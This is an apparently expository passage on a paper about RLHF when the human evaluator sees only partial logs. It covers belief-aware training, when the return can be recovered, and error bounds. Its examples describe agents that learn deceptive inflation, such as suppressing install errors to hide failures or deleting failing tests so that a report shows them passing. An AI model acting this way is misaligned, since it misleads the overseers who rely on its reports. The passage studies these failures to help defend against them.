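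In this environment, the learner also cannot detect a swap between the returns of stopping and of a hidden failure. Because rewards attach to states, the change must also swap the returns of the two runs that produce the empty log. One of these runs does nothing, and the other skips the drivers and tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed, which always fails. The evaluator is equally suspicious of both logs, so both ratings stay the same. If the evaluator were more suspicious of one log than of the other, at least one rating would change and the learner could rule out the swap.

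Larger changes of this kind can make the worst policy look best. With p_hide = 0.5, the learner can add 20 to the return of each hidden failure and subtract 20 from the return of each run that stops without trying to install CUDA, without changing any of the five ratings. The policy that skips the drivers and hides the certain failure then has an inferred value of −6 + 20 = 14, the highest of any policy. Its true value is −6, compared with 3.5 for the best policy, so the regret is 9.5.

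In the NumPy example there are six runs and five logs, but the returns in im Γ vary in only five independent ways. The only runs that look alike are stopping after Python and installing NumPy silently. Let G′ be a change in the ambiguity. The evaluator recognises each of the other four runs, so G′ is zero on all of them. Like any return in im Γ, it also satisfies

G′(Python, then stop) + G′(NumPy fails at once) = G′(stop at once) + G′(Python, then NumPy fails)

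Every term except the first is zero, so the first is zero too. The evaluator's average of G′ over the two lookalike runs must also be zero. If p_default is above zero, G′ is therefore also zero for the silent success, and no ambiguity remains.

The same steps show how a learner can use the evaluator's ratings of runs with unique logs to find the returns of two runs that produce the same log. Suppose stopping at once is worth 0 and p_default is 0.9. The evaluator rates an immediate NumPy failure at −1, a NumPy failure after Python at 0, and the log that mentions only Python at 5.5. The learner can then correctly infer that stopping after Python is worth 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1 and that the silent success is worth (5.5 − 0.1 · 1)/0.9 = 6.

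Suppose that observations are deterministic and that the evaluator considers only runs that fit the log. G_obs, the mistaken return that standard training learns, gives every run that produces a log the rating of that log. Averaging over those runs gives the same rating, so B·G_obs = B·G, and G_obs is feedback-compatible whenever some reward can produce it. In the CUDA example some reward can, so even a learner that knows B exactly has no evidence against G_obs. In the NumPy example G_obs violates the equation above, so the learner can reject it. Under these assumptions, knowing the evaluator's beliefs protects the learner from this mistake only if the structure of the environment rules out G_obs.

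### Putting the beliefs into the training loss

A learner does not have to solve such equations by hand. In Appendix C.3, Lang and colleagues adapt the usual training procedure. The learner starts with a reward function R_θ, whose adjustable parameters are θ. For each pair of observation sequences in the data, it adds up the rewards along every possible run, averages these returns with the evaluator's beliefs, and predicts the evaluator's choice:

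P_θ(ω ≻ ω′) = σ(β((B·Γ·R_θ)(ω) − (B·Γ·R_θ)(ω′)))

The loss is the average of −log P_θ(chosen ≻ rejected) over the N comparisons in the data. It is large when the learner assigns low probability to the evaluator's choices. Training adjusts θ to reduce it. Standard RLHF uses the same loss without B, as if the evaluator had seen the runs themselves.

Proposition C.5 describes where this leads. The loss is differentiable in θ, so gradient methods apply. With unlimited data, its minimisers are exactly the parameters for which

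Γ·R_θ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

In terms of the reward, R_θ equals R plus a constant plus any element of ker(B·Γ).

The proof combines the theorem with a standard fact about the loss. As the data grow, the observed choice frequencies approach the true choice probabilities, and the loss approaches the cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. For each pair of observation sequences, the cross-entropy is smallest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data, a minimiser must reproduce all the true choice probabilities, and the theorem describes the returns that do so.

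The proposition also requires that R_θ can represent every reward function on states. If θ is a list with one reward per state, the procedure is a form of logistic regression and the loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor fit. This is not guaranteed if R_θ is a neural network.

Even when the fit is perfect, the starting values and the details of the optimiser determine which minimiser training reaches, because all minimisers have the same loss. If the ambiguity is nonzero, nothing in the procedure favours the true return.

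The procedure needs an explicit matrix B, which may differ between evaluators and can be very large. With ten states and trajectories twenty states long, B can have up to 10²⁰ columns, one for each trajectory. Lang and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead estimate a generative model of the evaluator's beliefs. They add that people do not form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment anyway.

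### Does belief-aware training work in simulation?

Lang and colleagues compared standard and belief-aware training in four settings of the shell-command examples, all with r = 1. They reused the set-up of their threshold experiments and gave the belief-aware learner the simulated evaluator's true belief matrix. They trained each learner ten times per setting. In each setting, the ten runs of each learner led to the same policy.

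| Setting | Training | Learned action | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ | Failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Standard | Suppress errors | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation | 0.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Belief-aware | Suppress errors | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation | 0.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Standard | Normal logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification | 3.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Belief-aware | Stop | 0 | 5.4 | None | 0 |
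| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Standard | Stop | 4.5 | 0 | Both | 2 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Belief-aware | Default logging | 0 | 0.25 | None | 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Standard | Verbose logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification | 0.5 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Belief-aware | Default logging | 0 | 2.25 | None | 0 |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard training found it in none. In both NumPy successes the ambiguity is zero, so the theorem guarantees that any minimiser of the loss gives the best policy. Those runs mainly confirm that ordinary optimisation can reach a minimiser.

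The theorem gives no such guarantee for CUDA. At p = 0.5, the belief-aware learner still hides failures, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. At p = 0.1, the learner finds the best policy even though ambiguity remains, which they attribute to luck. The larger margin between actions at p = 0.1 may have helped. Once the drivers are installed, the true return from stopping is 3.5 higher than that of the next-best action. At p = 0.5, normal logging leads by only 0.5, so a much smaller error in the inferred return can change the learner's choice.

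The underestimation errors show that belief-aware training corrects the learner but not the evaluator. At p = 0.1, the evaluator believes that stopping is worth −4.4 and normal logging −2.5. The belief-aware learner correctly chooses to stop, so the evaluator prefers the system produced by standard training. A developer who chose between the two systems based on the evaluator's approval would pick the worse one.

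### Can correct beliefs make things worse?

In Example C.29, Lang and colleagues describe a case in which a learner does better by ignoring the fact that the evaluator's observations are partial. The evaluator cannot tell option a from option b, but recognises the third option, c, which is better than both. Since a and b are equally good, the evaluator's average for them is right, so standard training learns the correct return and chooses c.

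A belief-aware learner can infer only the average value under the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a and b are worth 0, c is worth 1, and the evaluator considers a and b equally likely. Scores of 2 for a and −2 for b fit the feedback as well as the true values do, but a learner that adopts them will choose a over c. These scores can be arbitrarily extreme, because adding any amount to a's score and subtracting the same amount from b's leaves the average unchanged.

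The true return is always compatible with the feedback, but so are returns like this one. Lang and colleagues conclude that a learner needs either a further assumption that favours safe candidates or a way to act cautiously when it cannot tell the candidates apart.

Their Example D.4, with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, shows why knowing the evaluator's beliefs may still help. The outcomes worth 1 and 10 look the same in the logs, so standard training must give them the same score, however the evaluator chooses between logs. The trained policy therefore never tries for the 10, because trying for it leads to the 0 one time in ten.

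A belief-aware learner can give different scores to the two outcomes that look alike to the evaluator. If the evaluator considers them equally likely and the recognisable outcome is scored 0, the learner knows that the two scores must add up to 11. It aims for the outcome worth 10 if it scores that outcome above about 5.8. But the feedback fits the reverse split equally well, and that split would lead the learner to aim for the outcome worth 1.

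A cautious learner could instead choose the policy with the best worst case over all compatible returns. In this example, it would mix the two aims so that the lookalike outcomes occur equally often, about 47% of the time each. Any undetectable error in their scores then cancels, just as it does in the evaluator's average. This policy has a true value of about 5.2 whichever compatible return is correct, compared with 9 for the best policy and at most 1 for standard training.

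## Which kinds of partial observation leave the return recoverable?

An evaluator's view can be incomplete because of hiding or noise. Hiding makes some runs always look exactly alike, as when an agent suppresses an error message. Noise blurs the record of each run so that it sometimes points to the wrong run, as when a camera is out of focus. If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs and has unlimited comparisons, it can usually recover the return up to a constant under noise, even when the evaluator often mistakes one run for another. Under hiding, it can do this only if the environment limits which returns are possible.

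Lang and colleagues cite an early RLHF experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched from a single angle and could not tell a hand that had grasped the ball from one that had only moved between the ball and the camera, and a sharper picture from the same angle would not have helped.

### Runs that always look alike

If observations are deterministic, B can be injective only if every run produces a different log. Otherwise, the evaluator gives fewer ratings than there are returns to recover, so B is not injective, whatever the evaluator believes (Lang and colleagues, Proposition C.11).

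Their Proposition C.25 describes the undetectable changes when the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule. Group together all runs that produce the same log ω. A change G′ to the return lies in ker B exactly when, for every group,

Σ B(ξ | ω) G′(ξ) = 0, where the sum runs over the runs ξ that produce ω

Each group gives one equation, so a group of k runs leaves k − 1 directions in which the return can change without affecting any rating. The count is the same for an irrational evaluator who considers only runs that fit the log.

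For example, suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass. The evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent fixed the bug, a 30% chance that it deleted the failing tests and a 10% chance that it hard-coded the expected outputs. If the returns for these runs are 10, −5 and −10, the evaluator rates the report at 3.5. Returns of 0, 15 and −10 give the same rating, but they make deleting the tests the best option. The feedback determines only a weighted average of the three returns, so any two of them could take any value.

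The CUDA example has three groups of two runs, so it has three free directions. The NumPy example has one such group and one free direction. Because returns must be sums of rewards on states, the learner can rule out one of the three directions in the CUDA example and the only direction in the NumPy example.

### When does the reward structure help?

The requirement that returns be sums of rewards helps only if runs share states in a way that links their returns. Lang and colleagues show in Proposition C.27 that it doesn't help if we can list the runs so that each contains a state that no earlier run contains. We can then set the reward of each new state in turn to give its run any return we like. Every return function is therefore possible, and every direction in ker B remains ambiguous.

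The coding example meets this condition if each of the three outcomes is a separate state. Any task in which a run consists of a single choice also meets it. Lang and colleagues note that papers on language models often describe RLHF this way, with one prompt and one response. In such a task, a return that fits the feedback can rank the worst option first, as in the earlier example with options a, b and c.

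Example C.32 shows how longer runs can help. The system starts in a visible state s and makes three moves. From s, it is equally likely to stay, move to u or move to v. The evaluator can tell when the system has left s but not whether it is in u or v. The two hidden states differ only in how long the system tends to remain there:

| Hidden state | Chance of staying at each step | Chance of returning to s |
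|---|---|---|
| u | p | 1 − p |
| v | 1 − p | p |

The evaluator knows these probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule. Let p = 0.8. If the system leaves s and returns after one step, the evaluator assigns probability 0.2 to its having visited u and 0.8 to its having visited v. If it returns after two steps, u and v are equally likely, because 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.2 · 0.8.

Suppose s is worth 0, there is no discounting, and the learner wants to find the rewards x of u and y of v. A run that never leaves s gives it a reference point. Relative to that run, suppose the evaluator rates both the one-step and the two-step absence at −3. The learner then knows that

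0.2x + 0.8y = −3 and x + y = −3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = −4. The length of the absence changes the odds of the two hidden states enough for the learner to work out each state's reward, even though the evaluator is never certain which state occurred.

This environment has 17 possible runs and only 8 logs, so ker B has nine dimensions. But there are only three rewards to learn, and no change to them changes the returns in a direction that lies in ker B.

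Recovery depends on the evaluator taking the timing into account. If they always considered u and v equally likely, or if p = ½, every rating would depend only on x + y. Similarly, in the earlier environment with two starting states, a and b, recovery fails only if the evaluator considers the direct route from b exactly γ times as likely as the direct route from a. Near these exceptional values, the return is still recoverable in principle, but small errors in the assumed beliefs can have large effects. Lang and colleagues caution that the ambiguity usually won't vanish.

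### Why noise does less damage

In Example C.30, Lang and colleagues consider two options, a and b, with rewards of −1 and 2. Each option produces its own label with probability 2/3 and the other option's label with probability 1/3. The evaluator initially considers both options equally likely, so after seeing either label they give it a 2/3 chance of being correct. Their ratings are

label a: ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 2 = 0

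label b: ⅓ · (−1) + ⅔ · 2 = 1

The noise has shrunk the difference from 3 to 1, but a learner that knows B can recover the original rewards. Each option's reward is twice the rating of its own label minus the rating of the other label, so the reward is 2 · 0 − 1 = −1 for a and 2 · 1 − 0 = 2 for b.

More generally, if a label is correct with probability q, the difference in ratings is 2q − 1 times the difference in rewards. The learner can recover the rewards for any q except ½. Even a label that is usually wrong is informative if the evaluator knows that it is usually wrong.

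Proposition C.13 extends the example to whole trajectories. Lang and colleagues say that a kernel has noise if the possible observation sequences are the trajectories themselves and the kernel is injective. They also assume a Bayesian evaluator whose prior gives every trajectory a positive probability. B is then injective if and only if the kernel is.

To see why, suppose a change G′ leaves every rating the same. By Bayes' rule, B(ξ | ω) is proportional to P(ω | ξ) · prior(ξ), so

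Σ P(ω | ξ) · prior(ξ) · G′(ξ) = 0 for every ω, where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ

There are as many equations as trajectories, and an injective kernel makes the equations independent. Their only solution is prior(ξ) · G′(ξ) = 0 for every ξ. Since the prior is never zero, G′ must be zero. If the evaluator's prior ruled out some trajectory, that trajectory's return would not affect any rating, so the learner could not infer the return from the ratings.

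The same argument works when the number of observation sequences differs from the number of runs. The kernel can be written as a table with one row per run and one column per observation sequence. For a Bayesian evaluator who rules nothing out, B is injective exactly when the rows are linearly independent, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. Hiding violates this condition because runs that always look alike have identical rows.

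If each observation depends only on the current state, a designer can start with a much smaller table, with one row per state. If its rows are linearly independent, so are the rows for complete runs. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) uses a similar condition to recover an unknown observation kernel from data, up to a relabelling of the states. That could help a learner that doesn't know the kernel, but the paper gives no way to find out what a person believes.

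### Is it enough for every run to leave different evidence?

It may seem that noise is harmless whenever each run has its own pattern of observations. Remark C.15 gives a counterexample with three options and three observations, here called x, y and z:

| Option | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

All three rows differ, so someone could identify an option from enough observations of it. But the row for c is the average of the rows for a and b, so an equal mix of a and b would produce the same observations as c.

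Suppose the evaluator initially considers the three options equally likely. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Observation | Belief in a | Belief in b | Belief in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| y | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| z | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 |

If the true rewards are 3, 0 and 0, the evaluator rates x at 4/3, y at 2/3 and z at 1. Rewards of 1, −2 and 4 produce the same ratings. For x, the calculation is (4 · 1 + 2 · (−2) + 3 · 4)/9 = 4/3. A learner that adopts these rewards chooses c instead of a and loses 3 in true reward.

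More comparisons would not help, because the rating of z is always the average of the other two. The learner therefore has to infer three rewards from two independent numbers.

Showing the evaluator two independent observations of the same option before each judgement would help. Both observations are x with probability 9/64 for c, but 10/64 for an even mixture of a and b. The mixture no longer has the same distribution as c, so the rows become linearly independent and the learner can recover all three rewards up to a constant.

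### What if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw?

If observations are random and the learner does not receive them, it has only an averaged choice probability for each pair of runs:

P(ξ ≻ ξ′) = Σ P(ω | ξ) · P(ω′ | ξ′) · P(ω ≻ ω′), where the sum runs over all pairs ω, ω′

The learner must undo this averaging before it can invert the sigmoid. Lang and colleagues define two operators to describe when it can. The operator O takes a score for each observation sequence and gives each run the average score of the observation sequences it might produce. The operator O⊗O does the same for pairs, turning a table of choice probabilities for pairs of observation sequences into a table for pairs of runs.

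One operator is provably injective exactly when the other is. By Theorem C.9, if O is injective, the learner can work out how the evaluator would choose between any two observation sequences. If the ambiguity is also zero, the learner can recover the return up to a constant.

In the labels example with β = 1, an evaluator who sees label b for one option and label a for the other chooses the one labelled b about 73.1% of the time. But the labels are sometimes wrong, so the evaluator chooses option b over option a only about 57.7% of the time. A learner that ignored the labelling errors would infer a reward difference of 0.31 instead of 3. Averaging turns a probability P into (1 + P)/3 here, so the learner can recover the original probability as 3 · 0.577 − 1 = 0.731. Inverting the sigmoid then gives a rating difference of 1, and inverting B gives the reward difference of 3.

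O is injective when the columns of the kernel table are linearly independent, whereas the condition for B concerned the rows. The two conditions are equivalent for a square table, which is why Corollary C.14 guarantees recovery from noisy observations even when the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw. If observations are deterministic, the columns are always independent because the learner can work out the log from the run, so hiding can prevent recovery only through B.

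Injectivity of O is sufficient but not necessary. Lang and colleagues describe an environment whose only possible run can produce two observation sequences. O isn't injective here, because two scores cannot be recovered from one average. But the learner has nothing to learn, because the evaluator rates both sequences the same and every choice probability is ½. The learner only needs the averaging to be reversible for choice probabilities that some return function could produce.

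This exception matters because O cannot be injective when there are more observation sequences than possible runs, and noise can easily produce that many. For instance, a blurred record can look like a sequence of states that could never occur.

### A checklist for a small system

A designer who can list every run and write down the evaluator's beliefs can check, before collecting any feedback, whether the return is recoverable.

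1. Arrange for the learner to receive what the evaluator sees. If this is impossible and observations are random, check that the columns of the kernel table are linearly independent.
2. If observations are deterministic, group the runs by log. If every run has its own log and the evaluator considers only runs that fit, the return is recoverable. Otherwise, add up k − 1 over the groups to find how many free directions the reward structure would have to remove.
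3. If observations are random and the evaluator is Bayesian and rules nothing out, check the rows of the kernel table. If they are linearly independent, the return is recoverable.
4. If these checks don't settle the matter, compute the rank of Γ minus the rank of B·Γ. The result is the number of independent directions in the ambiguity, and the return is recoverable if it is zero. It is 6 − 4 = 2 for the CUDA example and 5 − 5 = 0 for the NumPy example.
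5. If ambiguity remains, check whether it could change which policy is best. If so, change what the evaluator sees. A separate log entry for a hidden failure may be enough. Another option is to let the evaluator inspect some runs in full. With unlimited data, even rare inspections remove the ambiguity if every run has a chance of being chosen, although with limited data they may provide too few comparisons.
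6. Repeat the rank calculation with slightly different beliefs. If a small change makes the return unrecoverable, even a modest error in the assumed beliefs could lead the learner far from the true return.

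## How wrong may the assumed beliefs be?

The learner needs the belief matrix B to correct for the evaluator's partial view. A developer will know this matrix only approximately, so the learner works with B_Δ = B + Δ, where Δ is the error in the assumed beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero and Δ is small, the error in the inferred return is at most a constant times the size of Δ (Theorem 5.4). The constant, given in Theorem C.23 in the appendix, is usually too large to certify a particular system. A shorter proof gives a much smaller constant, but any proof must assume zero ambiguity.

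### A learner that overestimates the evaluator's certainty

Suppose a system can choose among three outcomes. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and a safe option is worth 0.9. The evaluator always recognises the safe option, but learns about the other two only from a report that may be wrong. After a report of success, the evaluator gives success a probability of 0.8 and failure 0.2. After a report of failure, the probabilities are the other way round. The ratings are therefore

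report of success: 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8

report of failure: 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2

safe option: 0.9

The learner can work out these ratings from the evaluator's choices, but it assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. To find the return x of a success and the return y of a failure, it solves

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.2

The solution is x = 0.875 and y = 0.125. The safe option, at 0.9, now looks best, so the learned policy chooses it and loses 0.1.

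The learner goes wrong because it underestimates how much the evaluator's doubt shrinks the gap in ratings. If the evaluator gives the reported outcome a probability of a and the learner assumes that probability is b, the inferred difference between success and failure is (2a − 1)/(2b − 1) times the true one. Here a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, so the factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The opposite mistake exaggerates the difference. A learner that assumes 0.7 infers returns of 1.25 and −0.25. This does no harm if the system can choose to succeed. But if an attempt succeeds only 80% of the time, its inferred value is 0.8 · 1.25 − 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.95. The learner then prefers the attempt to the safe option, although the attempt's true value is only 0.8.

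In both cases the inferred returns reproduce every rating exactly, because there are as many unknown returns as ratings. More comparisons would therefore not reveal that the assumed beliefs are wrong.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem measures a return function by its Euclidean length ‖G‖. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of a vector. Since the true return lies in im Γ, what matters is how B acts on the returns in that set. Lang and colleagues write r(B) for B restricted to im Γ, and the bound depends on two numbers:

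Y = ‖r(B)‖ and X = ‖(r(B)ᵀr(B))⁻¹‖

Y is the largest factor by which B multiplies the length of a return in im Γ. If s is the smallest such factor, then X = 1/s². The ambiguity is zero exactly when s is positive, because an ambiguous change to the return is one that B maps to zero.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The ambiguity is zero.
2. The learner knows what the evaluator observed and has the exact ratings B·G.
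3. The norm of Δ is at most ρ, where ρ ≤ Y and ρ ≤ −Y + √(Y² + 1/(2X)).
4. The learner infers the return G̃ in im Γ that brings B_Δ·G̃ as close as possible to B·G in Euclidean distance.

Under these conditions,

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1)

The same bound applies to the error in the expected return of every policy, so the regret is at most twice as large.

Comparisons determine the exact ratings only up to an additive constant, and only if the data are unlimited and the evaluator follows the Boltzmann model with a known β. The missing constant is harmless because the rows of B_Δ sum to 1, which means that adding c to every rating adds c to every inferred return. With limited data, the ratings also contain sampling error, which Zolnouri and Cayci, in a related setting, bound separately from the error due to inaccurate beliefs.

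The fourth condition matters when the learner has more ratings than it needs. If the assumed beliefs are wrong, there may then be no return that fits all the ratings. The theorem covers a learner that chooses the return with the smallest squared error. Belief-aware training instead fits choice probabilities with a logistic loss, which weights the errors differently and may select a different return.

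Only the second limit on ρ matters, because it is always stricter than the first. It is slightly less than s²/(4Y), which is at most Y/4.

The size of ρ depends on how large the errors in the assumed probabilities are and how the errors in different rows of Δ combine. In the example with three outcomes, the learner is off by 0.1 in each probability, and ρ = 0.2. The two rows of errors, (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), involve the same pair of outcomes and reinforce each other. If observations are deterministic and both the evaluator and the learner's model consider only runs that fit the log, each row involves different runs. The norm of Δ is then the length of its longest row, however many logs there are. Assuming a p_hide of 0.6 when the true value is 0.5 adds a row of length 0.14.

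### Why small errors in belief stay small

The proof compares the calculation that the learner performs with the one it would perform if it knew B. Write A for r(B) and A_Δ for the learner's version, r(B_Δ). A may have more rows than the dimension of im Γ, in which case it has no ordinary inverse. But AᵀA is invertible when the ambiguity is zero, because for any nonzero v in im Γ

v · (AᵀA)v = ‖Av‖² > 0

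The matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ therefore exists, and it undoes A. Linear regression uses the same formula. Applied to the ratings, it gives back the true return:

G = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(B·G)

The learner applies the formula with A_Δ in place of A, which gives the return G̃ that fits the ratings best. The error is therefore

G̃ − G = [(A_ΔᵀA_Δ)⁻¹A_Δᵀ − (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ](B·G)

It remains to bound the difference in brackets. Multiplying out A_ΔᵀA_Δ shows that it differs from AᵀA by at most

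ρ̃ = ρ(2Y + ρ)

in norm. Since AᵀA multiplies the length of every vector by at least 1/X, A_ΔᵀA_Δ multiplies it by at least 1/X − ρ̃. If this number is positive, A_ΔᵀA_Δ is invertible too, and the two inverses differ by at most

ρ̃X/(1/X − ρ̃)

Lang and colleagues take this step from earlier work by Laurent El Ghaoui. The theorem's limit on ρ is the value at which ρ̃ = 1/(2X). When ρ is below this limit, the denominator is at least 1/(2X), so the inverses differ by at most 2X²ρ̃.

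The learner also multiplies by A_Δᵀ instead of Aᵀ, which adds at most Xρ. The norm of the whole difference in brackets is therefore at most

2X²ρ̃(Y + ρ) + Xρ ≤ ρX(12XY² + 1)

where the inequality uses ρ ≤ Y to replace ρ̃ by 3Yρ and Y + ρ by 2Y. The length of B·G is at most Y‖G‖, and multiplying by it gives the bound in the theorem.

The Euclidean length of G̃ − G also bounds the error in every policy's expected return, and the general argument that turns error bounds into regret bounds then introduces the factor of 2.

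This bound shrinks to zero as Δ does, so the regret does too. The theorem thus establishes continuity, meaning that a developer who makes the model of the evaluator's beliefs accurate enough will get a policy as close to the best one as desired.

### What does the theorem guarantee in the example?

In the example with three outcomes, a run is a single choice, so every return function is possible and r(B) is B itself. B multiplies the difference between success and failure by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and leaves everything else at its full length. Hence Y = 1, s = 0.6 and X = 1/0.36, which is about 2.8. The theorem allows ρ up to

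−1 + √(1 + 0.18) ≈ 0.086

The learner's mistake has ρ = 0.2, so the theorem does not apply. It would apply if the assumed probabilities were off by at most 0.043 instead of 0.1, but it would still guarantee very little. Q is about 95 and ‖G‖ about 1.35, so at the largest permitted ρ the bound on the return error is about 11, while the outcomes range only from 0 to 1.

Remark C.24 gives a simpler bound for cases where B is square and invertible. The learner can then invert B_Δ directly, without forming AᵀA. If ρ is at most 1/(2‖B⁻¹‖), the inverses of B and B_Δ differ by at most 2ρ‖B⁻¹‖², and so

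‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ 2ρ · ‖B‖ · ‖B⁻¹‖² · ‖G‖

In the example, ‖B⁻¹‖ = 1/0.6, so the remark applies for ρ up to 0.3, which covers the learner's mistake. It bounds the error by about 1.49. The actual error is 0.18, since the learner puts success 0.125 too low and failure 0.125 too high. Doubling 1.49 gives a regret bound of about 3, but no policy has a regret above 1, so the remark adds no useful guarantee about this learner's policy.

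### Weak evidence magnifies mistakes

Now suppose the evaluator gives the reported outcome a probability of only 0.55. The evaluator then rates a report of success 0.55 and a report of failure 0.45. The learner must infer the whole difference between success and failure from this gap of 0.1, so small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs have large effects.

| Assumed probability | Inferred return of success | Inferred return of failure | Choice | Regret |
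|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Safe option | 0.1 |
| 0.55 (correct) | 1 | 0 | Success | 0 |
| 0.51 | 3 | −2 | Success | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | Failure | 1 |

With an assumed probability of 0.45, the learner treats a report of success as slight evidence of failure. It swaps the two returns and chooses to fail, which is the worst it can do. The same error of 0.1 would have caused no regret if the evaluator's true probability had been 0.8 and the learner had assumed 0.7.

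The result for 0.51 is fortunate. If an attempt succeeded only 60% of the time, its inferred value would be 0.6 · 3 − 0.4 · 2 = 1, so the learner would choose it over the safe option and lose 0.3.

At a probability of 0.5, which lies between 0.55 and 0.45, both reports would mean the same to the evaluator, and the learner could not distinguish success from failure. Moving from 0.55 to 0.5 requires a Δ of norm 0.1, which equals s. In general, s is the norm of the smallest change to r(B) that would create ambiguity, so a theorem that allows arbitrary errors in r(B) must keep ρ below s. Theorem C.23 sets a much stricter limit than that. Here X = 100, and the largest permitted ρ is about 0.0025, or an error of about 0.00125 in the assumed probability.

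The NumPy example shows the same effect in a case where B is not injective. The learner infers the return of a silent success, which is truly 6, from the rating of the ambiguous log. If it assumes a value p′ for p_default, the return it infers is

1 + 5 · p_default/p′

The ratio of the assumed belief to the true one is therefore what matters. Suppose that p_default is 0.1, NumPy installs successfully half the time and the penalty for verbose output is 1. Default logging is best, with a value of 3, but a learner that assumes p_default is 0.2 infers a return of 3.5 for the silent success. It values default logging at 1.75 and verbose logging at 2.5, so it chooses verbose logging. Its regret is 0.5, the same as with standard training.

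If p_default is 0.1, the learner makes the right choice as long as it assumes a value below 0.125. If p_default is 0.9, it makes the right choice even if it assumes 1. Theorem C.23 covers the 0.1 case only if the assumed value is within about 0.0005 of the true one.

### A shorter proof with a better bound

Much of the gap between these guarantees and the learner's actual tolerance comes from the proof. A more direct argument starts from the fact that the ratings are B·G = B_Δ·G − Δ·G. The learner's formula undoes B_Δ, so applying it to both sides gives

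G̃ = G − (A_ΔᵀA_Δ)⁻¹A_Δᵀ(Δ·G)

The matrix in front of Δ·G has norm 1/s_Δ, where s_Δ is the smallest factor by which B_Δ multiplies the length of a return in im Γ. Since Δ can lower this factor by at most ρ, s_Δ is at least s − ρ. Hence, if ρ is less than s,

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ‖G‖/s_Δ ≤ ρ‖G‖/(s − ρ)

For square matrices, the last expression is a standard bound on the error in solving linear equations. *A priori and a posteriori bounds in matrix computations*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, derives it in terms of the condition number Y/s. When the evaluator's probability is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9, the bound is 0.67 instead of 1.49.

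For small s, this bound grows like 1/s, while the one in Theorem C.23 grows like 1/s⁴. The proof of Theorem C.23 bounds the change in the whole regression formula for any list of ratings, but the problem is easier here because the true return fits the evaluator's ratings perfectly. Per-Åke Wedin proved a general error bound for least-squares problems, which Daužickaitė, Freitag and colleagues (2026) use to analyse a numerical solver in *Revisiting the role of reorthogonalisation in LSQR*. His bound includes a term that grows with the square of the condition number, multiplied by the size of the misfit. Here the misfit is zero, so the term vanishes.

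Theorem C.23's bound on the change in the whole formula can also be improved. Another of Wedin's bounds, which *Learning Arithmetic Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (2023) restates, would replace Q by 3XY and allow ρ up to s/2.

The table shows how far the learner can overstate the evaluator's probability before each of these results stops guaranteeing that the learner chooses success. Success is worth only 0.1 more than the safe option, so the guarantee requires an error bound below 0.05.

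| Result | True probability 0.8 | True probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem C.23 | 0.0002 | 0.00000015 |
| Wedin's bound on the formula | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| Remark C.24 | 0.003 | 0.00009 |
| Direct argument | 0.011 | 0.0018 |
| Actual tolerance | 0.075 | 0.0125 |

The direct argument also leads to a bound that a developer can calculate without knowing B or G. The length of G is at most the length of G̃ plus the length of the error. Substituting this into the first inequality and rearranging gives

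‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ‖G̃‖/(s_Δ − ρ), if ρ < s_Δ

The learner can compute s_Δ from its assumed beliefs, and it can minimize ‖G̃‖ by choosing the unknown constant in G̃ so that the inferred returns average zero. For the learner that assumes 0.9 instead of 0.8, the resulting bound is 0.21, close to the actual error of 0.18. The condition ρ < s_Δ also ensures that the ambiguity under the true beliefs is zero, because B then multiplies the length of every return in im Γ by at least s_Δ − ρ.

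The developer still needs a value for ρ, which is a claim about how well the assumed matrix describes a person's beliefs. None of these results shows how to measure ρ. In a post giving his own view of the paper, Lang says that specifying people's beliefs is probably unrealistic, even for simplified descriptions of what happened, because it would require immense progress in neuroscience and psychology.

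### Long runs

The factor ‖G‖ is also a problem because it sums squared returns over all possible trajectories, and the number of trajectories can grow exponentially with their length. The shorter proof has the same problem.

Suppose a run consists of 20 tasks, each worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The evaluator reads a report on each task, gives the reported result a probability of 0.8 and treats the tasks as independent. The learner assumes the evaluator uses 0.9, as before. No run has a return above 20, but ‖G‖ is about 10,500 because there are about a million possible runs.

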